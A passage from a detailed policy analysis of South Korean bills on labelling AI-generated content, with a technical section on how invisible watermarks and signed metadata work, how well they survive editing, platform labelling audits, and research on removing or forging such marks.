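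### Cost, mistakes and dishonest posters

The cost to platforms depends on how much AI content they have to detect themselves. A checkbox for uploaders to declare AI content is cheap. Reading the marks that AI companies put in their files costs more, since a platform needs a detector for each type of invisible watermark unless the companies agree on a common one. Searching every upload for unmarked AI content would be the most expensive and would produce mistakes. Cho's bill, as reported, would have platforms support watermarks and prevent tampering, which suggests they would mostly work with existing labels.

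The two approaches depend on each other here. If AI companies don't mark their files, platforms have to trust posters or guess which content is AI-generated. But the marks are of limited use to viewers if platforms strip them out or never show them.

An official at the Korea Internet Corporations Association, which represents platforms, told The Asia Business Daily that platforms should not be responsible when users damage or alter labels. Cho's bill partly meets this objection if it requires only reasonable technical measures and regulators don't treat every missing label as proof that those measures failed. A platform could then comply even when a determined user got around its measures.

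Duties on people who post are weak against anyone who wants to deceive, because that person can leave the box unticked. Supporters can reply that a false answer would at least break a rule, which it does not do now. The authorities would not have to show that the video misled anyone, but they would have to show that AI made it, which may be difficult if the watermark has not survived.

Honest posters could also get the label wrong. Many phones use AI to sharpen photographs, and reports of Cho's bill don't say how much editing triggers the duty. Japan's narrower rule for online election material, which takes effect in March 2027, exempts minor alterations and obvious illustrations, according to a summary from the communications ministry. The Korean platforms' association wants a similar exemption for creative work that is plainly AI-generated.

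Mistakenly labeling genuine footage as AI-generated does more damage because, like a forged watermark, it helps people dismiss a real recording. Platforms would therefore need to give posters a quick way to challenge a label. The reports of Cho's bill don't mention one.

### Platforms outside Korea

Much of this content is on foreign services. At the July meeting, the media regulator cited trade issues, technical workarounds and limited budgets as obstacles to regulating them. President Lee contrasted Korean portals, which block a post when a victim complains and then hear an appeal, with overseas platforms, where takedown procedures don't work properly. He told the regulator that these obstacles were no reason to do nothing.

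American technology companies are likely to oppose new duties. In *Proposed Amendments to Korea's Network Act to Control Content* (2025), the US industry group CCIA objected to an earlier proposal that would make large services, many of them American, police "false or manipulated information", a term it considered vague. That objection is weaker against a duty to preserve labels, which is more specific, but such a duty could still cause a trade dispute if it fell mainly on American companies.

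That proposal became law in July 2026, and early experience with it is discouraging. The law requires large platforms to adopt policies on false information, and the media regulator designated nine of them. Two months later, only DC Inside, a Korean forum site, had submitted its policy and operating data (서, 2026, *플랫폼 9곳 중 1곳만 자율규제 자료 제출*). Google, Meta, X and TikTok had not, nor had the Korean companies Naver and Kakao. The regulator's chair, Kim Jong-cheol, told the Assembly that the law gave him too little power to compel them.

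So borders only partly explain this failure. A label-preservation duty could fail in the same way if the regulator had no power to demand evidence of what platforms do. A fine of 10 million won would also do little to deter Google or Naver. Park Seong-hoon's March bill addresses a different part of the problem by requiring foreign companies' agents in Korea to accept complaints and report the outcome.

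Uneven compliance is also unfair to Korean companies. Under the July law, the Korea Internet Self-governance Organization (KISO), an industry body, has asked its members to delete or block three items it judged to be false information. One was an AI-made fake newspaper that distorted the history of the 18 May 1980 uprising in Gwangju. YouTube applies its own policies instead, and *KISO 허위조작정보 조치 사례 나왔다* (변, 2026) reports complaints that domestic platforms face stricter treatment. If only Korean platforms followed labelling rules, people who post deepfakes would have a reason to use foreign ones.

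### The dispute over the July 2026 law

Any Network Act bill on AI labels is now part of the debate about free speech. The Assembly passed the Act's false-information amendment by 170 votes to 3 on 24 December 2025, with many opposition members boycotting the vote, according to DW's *South Korea's 'fake news' law tests press autonomy* (2026). The amendment took effect on 7 July 2026.

Courts can now award up to five times the proven loss against news organisations and social media influencers, according to JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information* (2026). The claimant must show that the defendant spread false or manipulated content for profit or with intent to cause harm. Security Management's *South Korea Begins Enforcement of False Information Law* reports that the regulator can also fine people up to 1 billion won for distributing information more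 than twice after a court has found it false. Large platforms must set their own standards for judging false information and publish reports, according to Shin & Kim.

The People Power Party calls the law unconstitutional. On the day the law took effect, the party's floor leader, Jeong Jeom-sik, promised to file a constitutional complaint and completely rewrite it. *국힘, 개정 정보통신망법 총공세* (박윤호, 2026) reports that the party mainly objects to the state deciding what is true and what is hateful and punishing people accordingly. It is unconfirmed whether the party has filed the complaint.

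In June, Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, argued that the government could classify a post as illegal, for instance as hate speech, order a platform to block it, and seek criminal penalties if the platform refused (박윤호, 2026, *한동훈 “개정 정보통신망법 위헌 소지 커*).

That objection applies more to illegal information than to false information. The National Assembly Research Service points out that the government can issue corrective orders against illegal posts, while platforms manage false information as a separate category. Lee So-hyun (2026), in *It's Not Online Pre-Censorship*, reported that Ryu Shin-hwan, a member of the media regulator, defended the law as private self-regulation and denied that it amounts to prior censorship. The law exempts private chats and public-interest reporting. 유 (2026), in *"내 SNS 글도 처벌?"*, adds that it is aimed at repeated or profit-making falsehoods and excludes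 ordinary opinion.

The research service still criticises the July law. In a September report that 서 (2026) covers in *입법조사처 "7·7 정통망법, 표현의 자유 위축 우려"*, it warned that overlapping penalties could push people to censor themselves and that the law does too little to stop platforms from deleting too much. It proposed a separate online safety law under which platforms would act first and the government would supervise afterwards. Such a law could also include the label-preservation duty that Park Ji-yeon wants. In late October, more than 100 days after the July law took effect, people were still confused about whom its increased damages cover, according to 박민경 (2026), in *[7·7법 점검] ③ 중복 규제에 후속 입법 필요*.

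A labelling duty depends on how the content was made, while the July law depends on whether it is false or manipulated and, for increased damages, on why the person spread it. An old video of a real fire in another city, reposted as breaking news from Seoul, can fall under the July law but needs no AI label. A photorealistic AI image of an imaginary kitchen may need a label even if nobody uses it to make a false claim. The fake Gwangju newspaper raises both issues, and an AI label would not correct its false account of the uprising.

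Officials enforcing a labelling rule don't have to decide what is true, so the People Power Party's main objection to the July law doesn't apply. Its members can oppose that law and support AI labels without contradicting themselves, as several do. The exception is the emergency power in Cho's package, which would require an official to judge an item dangerous before the review committee had examined it. Dropping that power, or limiting it to advertisements, would make the labelling duties easier to defend.

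### Agreement and disagreement with the May bill

| | Kim's May bill | Cho's bill | July 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposed amendment to the AI Basic Act | Proposed amendment to the Network Act | In force, part of the Network Act |
| What it covers | AI-made sound, images and video that are hard to tell from reality | AI-generated content that people post | False or manipulated information, however made |
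| Who must act | AI companies mark the file; nobody may tamper with the mark | Posters label; large platforms protect labels; users may not tamper | Publishers must not spread it for profit or to cause harm; large platforms adopt policies |
| Main penalty | For tampering, up to two years in prison or a criminal fine of up to 20 million won | Administrative fine of up to 10 million won | Damages of up to five times the loss; fines of up to 1 billion won for repeat distribution |

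Kim and Cho agree that people who tamper with AI labels should face consequences, but they disagree about who else should be responsible. Kim relies on the AI company to insert a mark and on the threat of prosecution to protect it. Cho would also require the poster to declare AI content and the platform to keep the declaration attached, so a label lost at one stage could reappear at the next.

A law can ban tampering with AI labels without making it a crime. In February 2026 Lee Sang-hwi, another People Power Party lawmaker, proposed a ban similar to Kim's within the AI Basic Act, covering damaging, forging or altering AI labels, with an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (박영재, 2026, *국민의힘 이상휘 의원, AI 생성물 표시 훼손·위변조 금지법 발의*). A fine would suit the teacher who trims a logo from a diagram better than Kim's criminal penalty does.

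The Assembly could adopt both approaches, since the bills amend different Acts. It would have to align the two tampering bans, or the woman who cropped the fire clip could face prosecution under one law and an administrative fine under the other for the same edit. The science ministry is also preparing changes to the AI Basic Act, mainly to who must comply with it, and plans a public hearing on them in December 2026.

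## The case for narrower duties, divided between developers and services

Kim Dai-sik's May bill and Cho In-cheol's bill would both add to the labelling rules. Other lawmakers, and many companies and lawyers, think Article 31 already requires too many labels, or requires them from companies that are badly placed to apply them. On this view, the May bill would make matters worse by making watermarks a statutory requirement and making it punishable by prison to damage them, even though some files never needed them.

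Two bills from July 2026 respond to these complaints. One, from Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party, would exempt light editing. The other, from Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party, would divide the labelling work between AI developers and the services built on their models.

### Kim Woo-young's exemption for light editing

Kim Woo-young and 16 other lawmakers filed their bill on 8 July. According to *생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화* (박수형, 2026), it would lift the labelling duty where generative AI only assists with standard editing, or where it doesn't substantially change the material a user supplied or its meaning. The bill responds to a concern that the present law may cover AI that generates a background, corrects colours or tidies up a picture.

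Creators would benefit indirectly. The labelling duty falls on the company that supplies the editing tool, but a photographer who uses the tool can end up with a logo on a client's picture. In a statement reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Simple Editing Exempt from AI Labeling Obligation*, Kim Woo-young accepted the need for transparency but argued that labelling every simple correction doesn't fit how creators work.

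The exemption closely resembles the one in Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act. That exemption applies only to the machine-readable mark that an AI system's provider must add. A business that uses AI to make a deepfake must still disclose it under a separate paragraph. Press reports on the Korean bill do not make clear whether its exemption covers only ordinary output under Article 31(2) or also realistic output under Article 31(3). Most edited photographs look real, so the bill might do little for photographers if Article 31(3) still applied to those images.

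Background generation is harder to exempt than colour correction. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to add a statue of Mao Zedong to the background of a genuine photograph of a candidate bowing. The picture now shows a false scene, like the AI-generated photographs from the 2025 presidential election. Because the bill joins its two exemptions with "or", the tool's supplier could claim that it only assisted with editing, even though the edit changed the picture's meaning. A court might answer that adding a statue isn't "standard" editing. The Assembly could avoid this dispute by requiring both conditions.

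Companies would also struggle to apply a test based on meaning. Software can record that a customer replaced a background, but whether the new background misleads anyone may depend on a caption the customer writes later.

Kim Woo-young's bill would also change the exception for art, replacing the undefined "artistic or creative works" with "cultural products", a term from the Framework Act on the Promotion of Cultural Industries. Companies could label these products in the least intrusive way necessary. Commercial films and games clearly qualify. The definition depends partly on creating economic value, so amateurs who give their pictures away may find it harder to use the exception.

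### Ahn Cheol-soo's division of the work

Ahn's bill keeps the labels but changes who applies them. A developer would add machine-readable marks to AI output, and a company offering a service built on the developer's AI would add labels that people can recognise, 안 reports. 안 dates the bill to 26 July, while the Digital Policy Alert database records its introduction on 27 July.

The division follows what each company controls. A developer can hide a signal in a picture as its model generates it. A small company that sends its customers' requests to that model receives a finished file and can easily add a logo to it. It could add an invisible watermark too, but every such company would need technology that the developer may already have. A lawyer quoted by 조 therefore thinks it is more efficient to make model developers responsible for invisible marks.

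Shin & Kim explain that the transparency guidelines now place the duty on the company that ultimately supplies the AI product or service to users. A developer whose model reaches the public only through other companies' apps may therefore have no duty to label. Ahn's bill would give that developer a duty, which would reduce the technical burden on services without reducing the total amount of marking.

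Ahn's bill could even increase the marking required for a lifelike video, which needs only a visible label under the guidelines but should also carry a machine-readable mark under the bill. This would protect viewers better than the May bill, which appears to let a company choose between a visible and an invisible watermark. The People Power Party has no single position on how to fix the labelling rules. Both bills come from the party, but reports of Ahn's mention no crime of tampering.

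Dividing the work requires a clear line between developers and services. Lee Keun-woo (2026) explains in *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* how the ministry's guidelines on high-impact AI draw that line. A company that adds prompts and a search of its own documents to a general model probably remains a service operator, while one that retrains the model to assess loans may become a developer. A start-up that retrains an image model to draw in a particular style is harder to classify. If it counts as a developer, Ahn's bill could require it to apply both kinds of mark.

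Ahn's bill would also need a rule for marks that are lost between the developer and the service, for instance when the service resizes a picture. Lee, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, describes a possible model in the rules for high-impact AI. If the developer has taken certain safety measures, the law treats the service operator as having taken them too, unless the operator has significantly changed what the AI does. But the operator must be able to show that the developer took those measures, and the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate. A similar rule for watermarks would help services only if developers also had to give them a way to check the marks.

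### Progress in the Assembly

There is no confirmed committee vote on either bill. In late September 조 said the bill dividing the duty was under committee review, and in mid-November Lee Keun-woo wrote that it was still pending. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on AI labelling exemptions* (2026) lists Kim Woo-young's bill as under deliberation.

Kim Woo-young belongs to the majority party, which gives the editing exemption an advantage over Ahn's bill and the May bill. But the science ministry's reform could overtake all three. Hong reports that a study group the ministry set up in March has met 49 times to prepare it. The December hearing may show whether the government would accept a division like Ahn's.

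### What companies find difficult

Companies asked the ministry's support desk about transparency more than any other subject. Of the 461 online enquiries the desk had received by late September 2026, 212 (46%) were about transparency and 117 were about whether a system counts as high-impact AI, according to 조.

The figure is weaker evidence that the duties are too broad. It counts enquiries, and one company may have made several. Transparency duties also apply to every business that offers generative AI, so they would probably produce many questions even if the rules were clear. The total does not separate questions about labels from questions about the advance notice in Article 31(1), or show how many of the companies wanted an exemption rather than practical guidance, such as where to put a logo.

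조 also reports that some critics see little reason to use invisible marks if companies must give a notice alongside them. Ahn's bill might not satisfy these critics, because it would relieve the service only of the invisible marking, and the service would still have to tell people about the AI.

Large companies also want the Act's scope changed. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents them, sent the ministry 19 requests, including one to divide the duties between developers and service operators by role, according to *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박동해, 2026). The American industry group CCIA had asked for a similar division a year earlier in its comments on the draft enforcement decree, and had called the term for AI businesses too broad and inconsistent (CCIA, 2025).

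The federation also wants the Act to define generative AI as AI whose purpose is to make content such as text, pictures and video. The present definition covers systems that produce output by imitating the structure and characteristics of their input data. The federation fears that this includes software that calculates a score or probability, which would then need a label. That reading seems strained, but the definition's examples of output are open-ended. A narrower definition would not make viewers easier to deceive, because people don't confuse a calculated score with a real photograph.

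Its request about AI that companies use internally matters less for labels, because the decree already exempts such AI. It is unclear whether the exemption applies when a holding company shares a system with affiliates that are separate legal entities.

Start-ups have less money and fewer engineers for compliance, and the Act covers companies of all sizes, as eWeek's *South Korea Passes ‘World’s First’ Law to Label AI-Generated Content* notes. Many start-ups build on models they don't control. At the November forum on the planned AI user protection law, Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association warned that services could become responsible for technical features they cannot change, 서 reported. Han was discussing a different law, but an invisible watermark inside another company's model is a good example of such a feature.

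### A screenshot from a game

If a game studio's artists use an AI tool to make a realistic mountain valley during development, the studio counts as a user under the ministry's guidelines and has no labelling duty, even if a player saves a picture of the valley and posts it online. Lee Keun-woo compares such companies to a bakery, which isn't in the oven business just because it bakes bread in an oven it bought.

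The National Assembly Research Service took a stricter view in May 2025, before the guidelines existed. It told a lawmaker that a game containing images from a generator such as Midjourney would probably count as an AI product, making the company behind it an AI business operator, Shin & Kim reported at the time. The service added that this could depend on how much AI and human work went into each game. If a game qualified, human editing of the AI material would not remove the duties, according to ZUM News' *South Korea's AI-Generated Games Face Regulatory Hurdles*. The service's opinion has no legal force, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

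If the game generates the valley as the player explores, the studio is a service operator, and the guidelines require it to label files that leave the game through its own download or sharing functions, such as a share button. The screenshot keys on the player's phone probably would not count, because the studio doesn't provide them.

문 reported that Jeong Ho-seon, the Hwawoo lawyer who advised game companies in August, would excuse both and considered a label on every file excessive given the Act's purpose. Shin & Kim's summary of the guidelines lists no such exception for games.

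If the valley looks realistic, the May bill would make Jeong's position harder to defend, because the statute would require a mark in the output itself. Kim Woo-young's editing exemption would not help the studio, because the game creates the valley instead of editing something the player supplied. But the clause on cultural products might let the studio use a loading-screen notice or a hidden mark. Under Ahn's bill, the supplier of the image model would add a machine-readable mark and the studio would inform players. Cho's bill could make the player label the post, if saving a view counts as making AI content.

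An exemption for every game screenshot would be too broad. Viewers don't need a warning that a dragon's castle isn't real, but they could mistake a picture from a realistic war game for a news photograph.

### A retouched photograph

If an AI service brightens the colours of a wedding photograph and replaces a grey sky with a blue one, the service probably has to label the result under the present law, because Article 31(2) contains no exception for small changes. If the picture also counts as deepfake output, the label has to be visible. The Act doesn't specify how much of a real photograph AI must change before the picture counts as artificial.

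The May bill would leave that question open while making it a crime to remove or damage a label. If the service put a logo in the corner and the photographer cropped it out before printing the album, prosecutors might treat the cropping as damage to a protected mark. This is the best argument for deciding which pictures need labels before punishing anyone for removing them.

Kim Woo-young's bill is meant to exempt uses such as colour correction and background generation, so it suits the wedding photograph well. If the photographer then uses the same service to erase a police officer from a picture of a protest, the edit is technically much like erasing a stranger from the wedding group. But it changes what the picture shows about a public event, so the exemption for unchanged meaning should not apply. The service may have no reliable way to tell the two edits apart, and might label both or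 neither.

Reports of Ahn's bill mention no exemption for editing, so both pictures could have to carry a machine-readable mark and a label people can recognise. The couple would probably not mind the hidden mark but might well object to a logo. Cho's bill would add a duty for anyone who posted the pictures, although it is unclear whether a real photograph with an artificial sky counts as AI-generated content.

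| | Realistic scenery that a game generates and the player exports | Wedding photograph with an AI-generated sky |
|---|---|---|
| Present law and guidelines | Studio labels the exported file, though Hwawoo thinks a general notice is enough | Editing service labels the file; a visible label if the picture counts as deepfake output |
| May bill | Mark in the output itself; cropping it out may be a crime | The same, if the picture counts as deepfake output |
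| Kim Woo-young's bill | Least intrusive label, as a cultural product | Probably exempt, if the exemption covers realistic images |
| Ahn's bill | Model developer adds a machine-readable mark; studio informs players | Developer adds a machine-readable mark; editing service adds a label people can recognise |
| Cho's bill | Player may have to label the post; large platforms preserve labels | Person who posts it may have to label it; large platforms preserve labels |

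### Repeal, exemptions and the viewer

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, would go further than either July bill. It wants the Assembly to remove the disclosure duties in Article 31. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, written before the government finished the enforcement decree, ITIF objects that people can strip the marks and that Koreans will still find unlabelled AI content on foreign platforms. Viewers may then wrongly treat labels as a guide to what they can trust. ITIF also argues that labels don't address the harms that prompted the law, such as disinformation and abusive deepfakes.

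ITIF would instead have the government promote voluntary standards for recording where content comes from, teach people to judge it, and pass targeted laws on harms such as online harassment. One such standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a secure record of a file's source and history. For the wedding photograph, a record that AI replaced the sky would be more accurate than a logo labeling the whole picture AI-generated. But a company whose customers want convincing fakes has little reason to adopt a voluntary standard, and a law against harassment does not help someone judge whether a picture of a fire is real.

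ITIF's point about partial labelling also counts against Kim Woo-young's exemption. If Korean companies could lawfully leave some AI-edited pictures unmarked, viewers could infer even less from a missing label than they can now. Someone looking at the picture of the bowing candidate can't tell whether AI adjusted the light or added the statue. Supporters of the exemption can reply that putting the same label on the wedding photograph and the forgery doesn't help that viewer either, and that people may stop noticing labels if ordinary phone pictures carry them.

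Exemptions also make evasion easier. A company that sells face-swapping software could describe it as an editing assistant, since the customer supplies the original photograph. A customer could also build a fabrication gradually, changing the crowd first and then the words on its banners, with each change small enough to be exempt. The law could require the service to compare the final picture with the original instead of judging each edit separately. That would work only within one service, because a customer could save the picture partway through and upload it to another service as a new original.

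Combining the July bills would reduce the damage from a mistaken exemption. The Assembly could exempt light editing from the visible label but keep Ahn's machine-readable mark on every file that generative AI has changed. The wedding album would have no logos, and a newspaper or platform that doubted the protest photograph could still check it for AI editing. Ordinary viewers would get no warning unless a platform showed them one. The check would also work only if the hidden mark survived any later changes to the file.

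## Whether marks survive editing, reposting and deliberate removal

Kim Dai-sik's May bill and Ahn Cheol-soo's plan for machine-readable marks both depend on a mark inside a file staying with the content as it is shared, long after any caption is lost. The best invisible watermarks now survive most ordinary handling of a picture, but metadata labels are often lost at the first upload. No kind of mark is safe from deliberate removal.

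### How an invisible watermark works

Most recent systems use two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built the system that marks all of Google's AI-generated images. The encoder takes a finished picture and a short message in bits (ones and zeros), and changes the pixels slightly in a pattern that depends on both. The decoder estimates from the picture alone, without the original, whether a mark is present and what the message is.

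Engineers train the two networks together. In each round, the encoder marks a picture with a message. Software then crops, compresses or otherwise alters the picture, and the decoder tries to recover the message. The training process adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors while keeping the marked picture close to the original. The encoder gradually learns to make patterns that survive those alterations. Alterations that were not part of the training may still erase the mark.

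A stronger pattern survives more editing but becomes visible, and a longer message leaves less strength for each bit. Plain pictures are especially hard to mark because a flat colour or slow gradient does little to hide the pattern. To measure visibility, Google showed people 1,000 AI-generated pictures with and without marks and asked them to look for flaws. Of the eight methods compared, SynthID added the fewest visible flaws, and StegaStamp, an older method known for its toughness, added the most.

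A company can also build the mark into the image generator. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) retrained the last stage of a generator so that every picture it made carried the same 48-bit signature. The retraining took about a minute on one graphics processor.

### The detection arithmetic

To check a picture for this kind of mark, the detector extracts 48 bits and counts how many match the company's signature. Editing damages some of the bits, so the company has to set a threshold for accepting a partial match, for example at least 40 of the 48.

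The detector also reads 48 bits from an unmarked picture, but each bit independently has only a 1/2 chance of matching the signature. Of the 2^48 (roughly 281 trillion) possible results, about 465 million have 40 or more matches, so the detector gives a false alarm for about 1.7 in every million unmarked pictures.

Now suppose that editing flips each bit of a marked picture with probability p, independently of the others. The detector still finds the mark if no more than 8 of the 48 bits flip. The probability of that is the sum, for j from 0 to 8, of

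C(48, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(48 − j)

where C(48, j) is the number of ways to choose j bits out of 48. If p is 10%, editing flips 4.8 bits on average, and the detector still finds 95.4% of marked pictures. If p is 25%, it flips 12 bits on average, and the detector finds only 11.9%.

| | At least 40 matches | At least 36 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Marked picture, 10% of bits flipped | 95.4% detected | 99.9% detected |
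| Marked picture, 25% of bits flipped | 11.9% detected | 57.7% detected |
| Unmarked picture | 1.7 false alarms per million | 359 false alarms per million |

Lowering the threshold to 36 would make many damaged marks detectable, but a platform that checked 10 million genuine photographs a day would wrongly flag about 3,600 of them instead of 17.

Longer marks ease this problem. With 256 bits and a similar false-alarm rate, a detector could tolerate 90 wrong bits and would find more than 99.9% of marks even when editing flipped a quarter of the bits. But *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of image watermarks, found that a 1,024-bit mark held up no better than some 256-bit ones, because more bits had to share the same faint pattern.

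Fernandez and colleagues found that the raw bits their detector read from unmarked pictures were biased and correlated, unlike fair, independent coin flips, so they added a correction. Gowal and colleagues avoid the coin-flip assumption by running the detector on large sets of pictures to set their threshold. Abud and colleagues checked the formula against 100,000 unmarked pictures and found that it changed the measured detection rates only slightly.

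The assumption that edits flip bits independently is less likely to hold. A single crop can damage many bits at once, so it may leave one picture's mark almost intact and destroy another's. The table's percentages are best read as a guide to how sharply detection falls once damage passes a certain point.

### How a signed metadata label works

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. An AI tool that follows the standard writes a record of what made each picture and when. It then adds a hash to the record, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one pixel changes. The company behind the tool signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer.

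Anyone with suitable software can check the result. The software confirms that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer and verifies the signature with the certificate's public key. It then recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the record. The check fails if the picture or the record has changed since signing. An editing program that supports the standard can add a new signed entry for its own changes and keep the earlier entries.

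A signed record gives much more information than a watermark, and the chance of a false match is negligible. But the signature protects the record only against alteration, not against deletion. A file that has lost its record, as every screenshot has, looks like the billions of files that never had one.

A valid signature also shows only who made the statement in the record, not whether it is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) demonstrates this by signing 500 AI images that carry an invisible watermark with records that describe them as human-edited, so the signed record and the hidden mark contradict each other.

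### Compression, cropping and screenshots

Google's own robustness test used 10,000 photographs and 30 common alterations, including compression, rotation, colour filters and overlaid text. Gowal and colleagues set each detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies, detected 99.98% of marked pictures when the strength of the alterations varied at random, and 99.72% at the most severe settings. When the researchers combined several severe alterations, it detected 98.06%.

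The next best method detected 90.62% on average and 83.37% at the severe settings. StegaStamp found almost all of its marks after noise and compression but only about a quarter after geometric changes such as rotation. A test can therefore overstate a mark's durability if it leaves out an alteration the mark can't withstand.

These figures allow far more false alarms than the 48-bit example. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector wrongly flags 1,000 pictures in every million. That is acceptable for comparing methods but too many for a platform that labels uploads automatically.

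Abud and colleagues tested 32 watermarking methods, though not SynthID, against 34 kinds of alteration, with the false alarm rate set at 0.01%. Many modern methods tolerated moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. Larger crops and rotations other than right-angle turns did much more damage. Rotation matters because people who photograph a screen instead of saving the file usually tilt the picture a little.

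Marks also tend to survive better in larger pictures. JPEG compression, the usual way to reduce a photograph's file size, flipped an average of 20% of the mark's bits in pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, but only 7% in pictures of 2040 by 1300. In the 48-bit example, a detector would find about 36% of marks at the higher error rate and 99% at the lower. These averages suggest that a thumbnail from a group chat would be harder to check than the original, but they cover 24 methods of very different quality, so they don't predict how any one product would perform.

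A screenshot combines several of these changes. *Authenticated Contradictions* simulates a screenshot by shrinking the picture to 75% of its size, compressing it and enlarging it again. No single step is especially harmful to a good invisible watermark, but together they do more damage.

*VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four marking methods on 1,350 clips from three AI video generators. The detectors made almost no mistakes on unedited clips. They also worked well when the researchers blurred the picture, averaged neighbouring frames or dropped some frames at random. But every method began to miss marks once MPEG-4 compression became heavy enough to spoil the picture. Apps may compress a video each time someone forwards it, so marks are harder to detect in a clip that has circulated widely than in a fresh download.

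Whether marks in audio survive seems less settled. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine audio marks against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings, using more than 200,000 marked recordings. No mark withstood every kind of distortion. The distortions included playing a recording aloud and re-recording it, which none of the nine methods' developers had claimed their marks would survive.

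Even trimming a recording can defeat some audio marks. *CRAW* (2026) compares six marks, one of them new, using a score that combines missed marks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Converting the sound to a lower sampling rate usually left scores above 0.99, but cutting the start of a recording lowered the scores of the established methods WavMark and AudioSeal to 0.01 and 0.10. Two others, including the new one, stayed at 0.99, so it is possible to design a mark that survives this cut. The failures still matter because removing the first seconds of a recording is a very common edit.

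A visible logo, by contrast, survives compression and screenshots as long as the picture is recognisable. But cropping can remove a logo in the corner, and the woman who cropped the street-fire clip needed no special software. A logo across the middle of the frame would be much harder to crop out, but it would also annoy viewers much more.

Cropping is more likely to remove a visible mark than one that viewers cannot see.

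### What platforms do with the marks

A mark that survives editing helps viewers only if somebody reads it and shows them the result. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok was the first social media company to agree to label AI content automatically using C2PA records. Other large platforms made similar promises, but audits have found that they keep them only some of the time.

Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools in early 2026 and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a file was labelled also depended on the tool that made it and the device used to upload it.

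These were easy cases because the files came straight from well-known companies and nobody had tried to hide their origin. But every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than in Indicator's October 2025 audit of 516 posts.

One problem is that companies label AI content in different ways. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news media, explains that Meta's AI tool labels images using an IPTC metadata field, while OpenAI and Google use C2PA records. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Even if Korean law required every company to attach a metadata label, viewers could still not be told that content was AI-generated if platforms checked for a different type of label.

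The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms to check whether the record itself survives, and all eight stripped it out, according to the text of the Post's report in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, in a notice inside the clip's description. Once a platform has removed the record, nobody who downloads the clip can check it, even if the platform showed its own label. The Post and Indicator tested international services, so their results don't show how Naver or KakaoTalk would perform.

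Invisible watermarks avoid the stripping problem, but only software with the right decoder can read them. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public in October 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes the detector as a way to check for content from Google and its industry partners. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) lists those partners as OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao.

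A Korean who receives the street-fire clip can therefore now upload it to check for a mark from any of these four companies. If the detector finds nothing, the clip may still come from another company's generator, or editing may have damaged the mark. Google limits daily use and bars bulk checks by software, so a platform could not screen its uploads through the public site and would need its own access to the detector.

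Other companies' detectors can be hard to find. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies and found them for only six. It fooled all but one of those it found.

### Deliberate removal

For people who intend to deceive, metadata is the easiest mark to remove, since deleting it doesn't change the picture. Visible logos aren't much safer. Gowal and colleagues consider them ineffective because software can now remove them automatically, and instructions for removing them were already spreading on Korean social media when Kim filed the May bill.

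Invisible watermarks survive longer, but researchers have defeated most of those they have tested. In Abud and colleagues' comparison, the most destructive attacks pushed the error rate towards 50% for most marks that a company adds after generating the image. At that rate, the detector does no better than chance. Marks built into the generation process held up considerably better, though none of the methods withstood every attack.

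Jiang and colleagues found that attackers with a copy of the detector could remove every mark made by the three video methods tested without visibly harming the video. Attackers who could only submit clips and see the results needed many attempts but often succeeded. For audio, Wen and colleagues found eight attacks that were highly effective against all nine marks tested, even though the attacker didn't know how the marks worked.

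Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, and that they aim to make attacks on Google's SynthID difficult and expensive. The 99.72% detection rate applies to common edits at their most severe, so it isn't the chance of catching a determined forger.

Making marks hard to remove is still useful. Someone who reposts a funny clip won't bother to remove the mark, and neither will most people who pass on a rumour they believe. People running a political operation or a commercial fraud may think it worth the effort. If removal works, the fakes that still carry marks will over time tend to be the careless and harmless ones, and a missing mark will be weak evidence that something is genuine.

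The results also make it risky to distribute detectors freely. Viewers, newspapers and platforms need them to read the marks, but each copy that leaves a company's control could help an attacker. Google's public site is a compromise that lets people check a file without giving them the detector. A Korean rule requiring companies to provide detection could allow the same arrangement, with wider access for platforms that keep the software secure.

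### Forged marks on genuine pictures

Someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording can add a fake AI logo to it, which needs no technical knowledge of watermarks. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) includes a category of authentic videos with fake AI logos added, to test whether automated detectors recognise AI video itself or rely on logos. A platform whose detector relied on logos could label the genuine recording as AI and miss an AI video whose logo had been cropped out.

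Ordinary editing almost never causes a detector to find an invisible watermark in a genuine video. When Jiang and colleagues compressed, blurred and cropped such videos, the false-alarm rate stayed near zero. An attacker with a copy of the detector could forge a watermark with smaller changes than removing one required, because developers had trained their systems to resist removal and largely neglected forgery. An attacker who could only submit clips to the detector had much less success.

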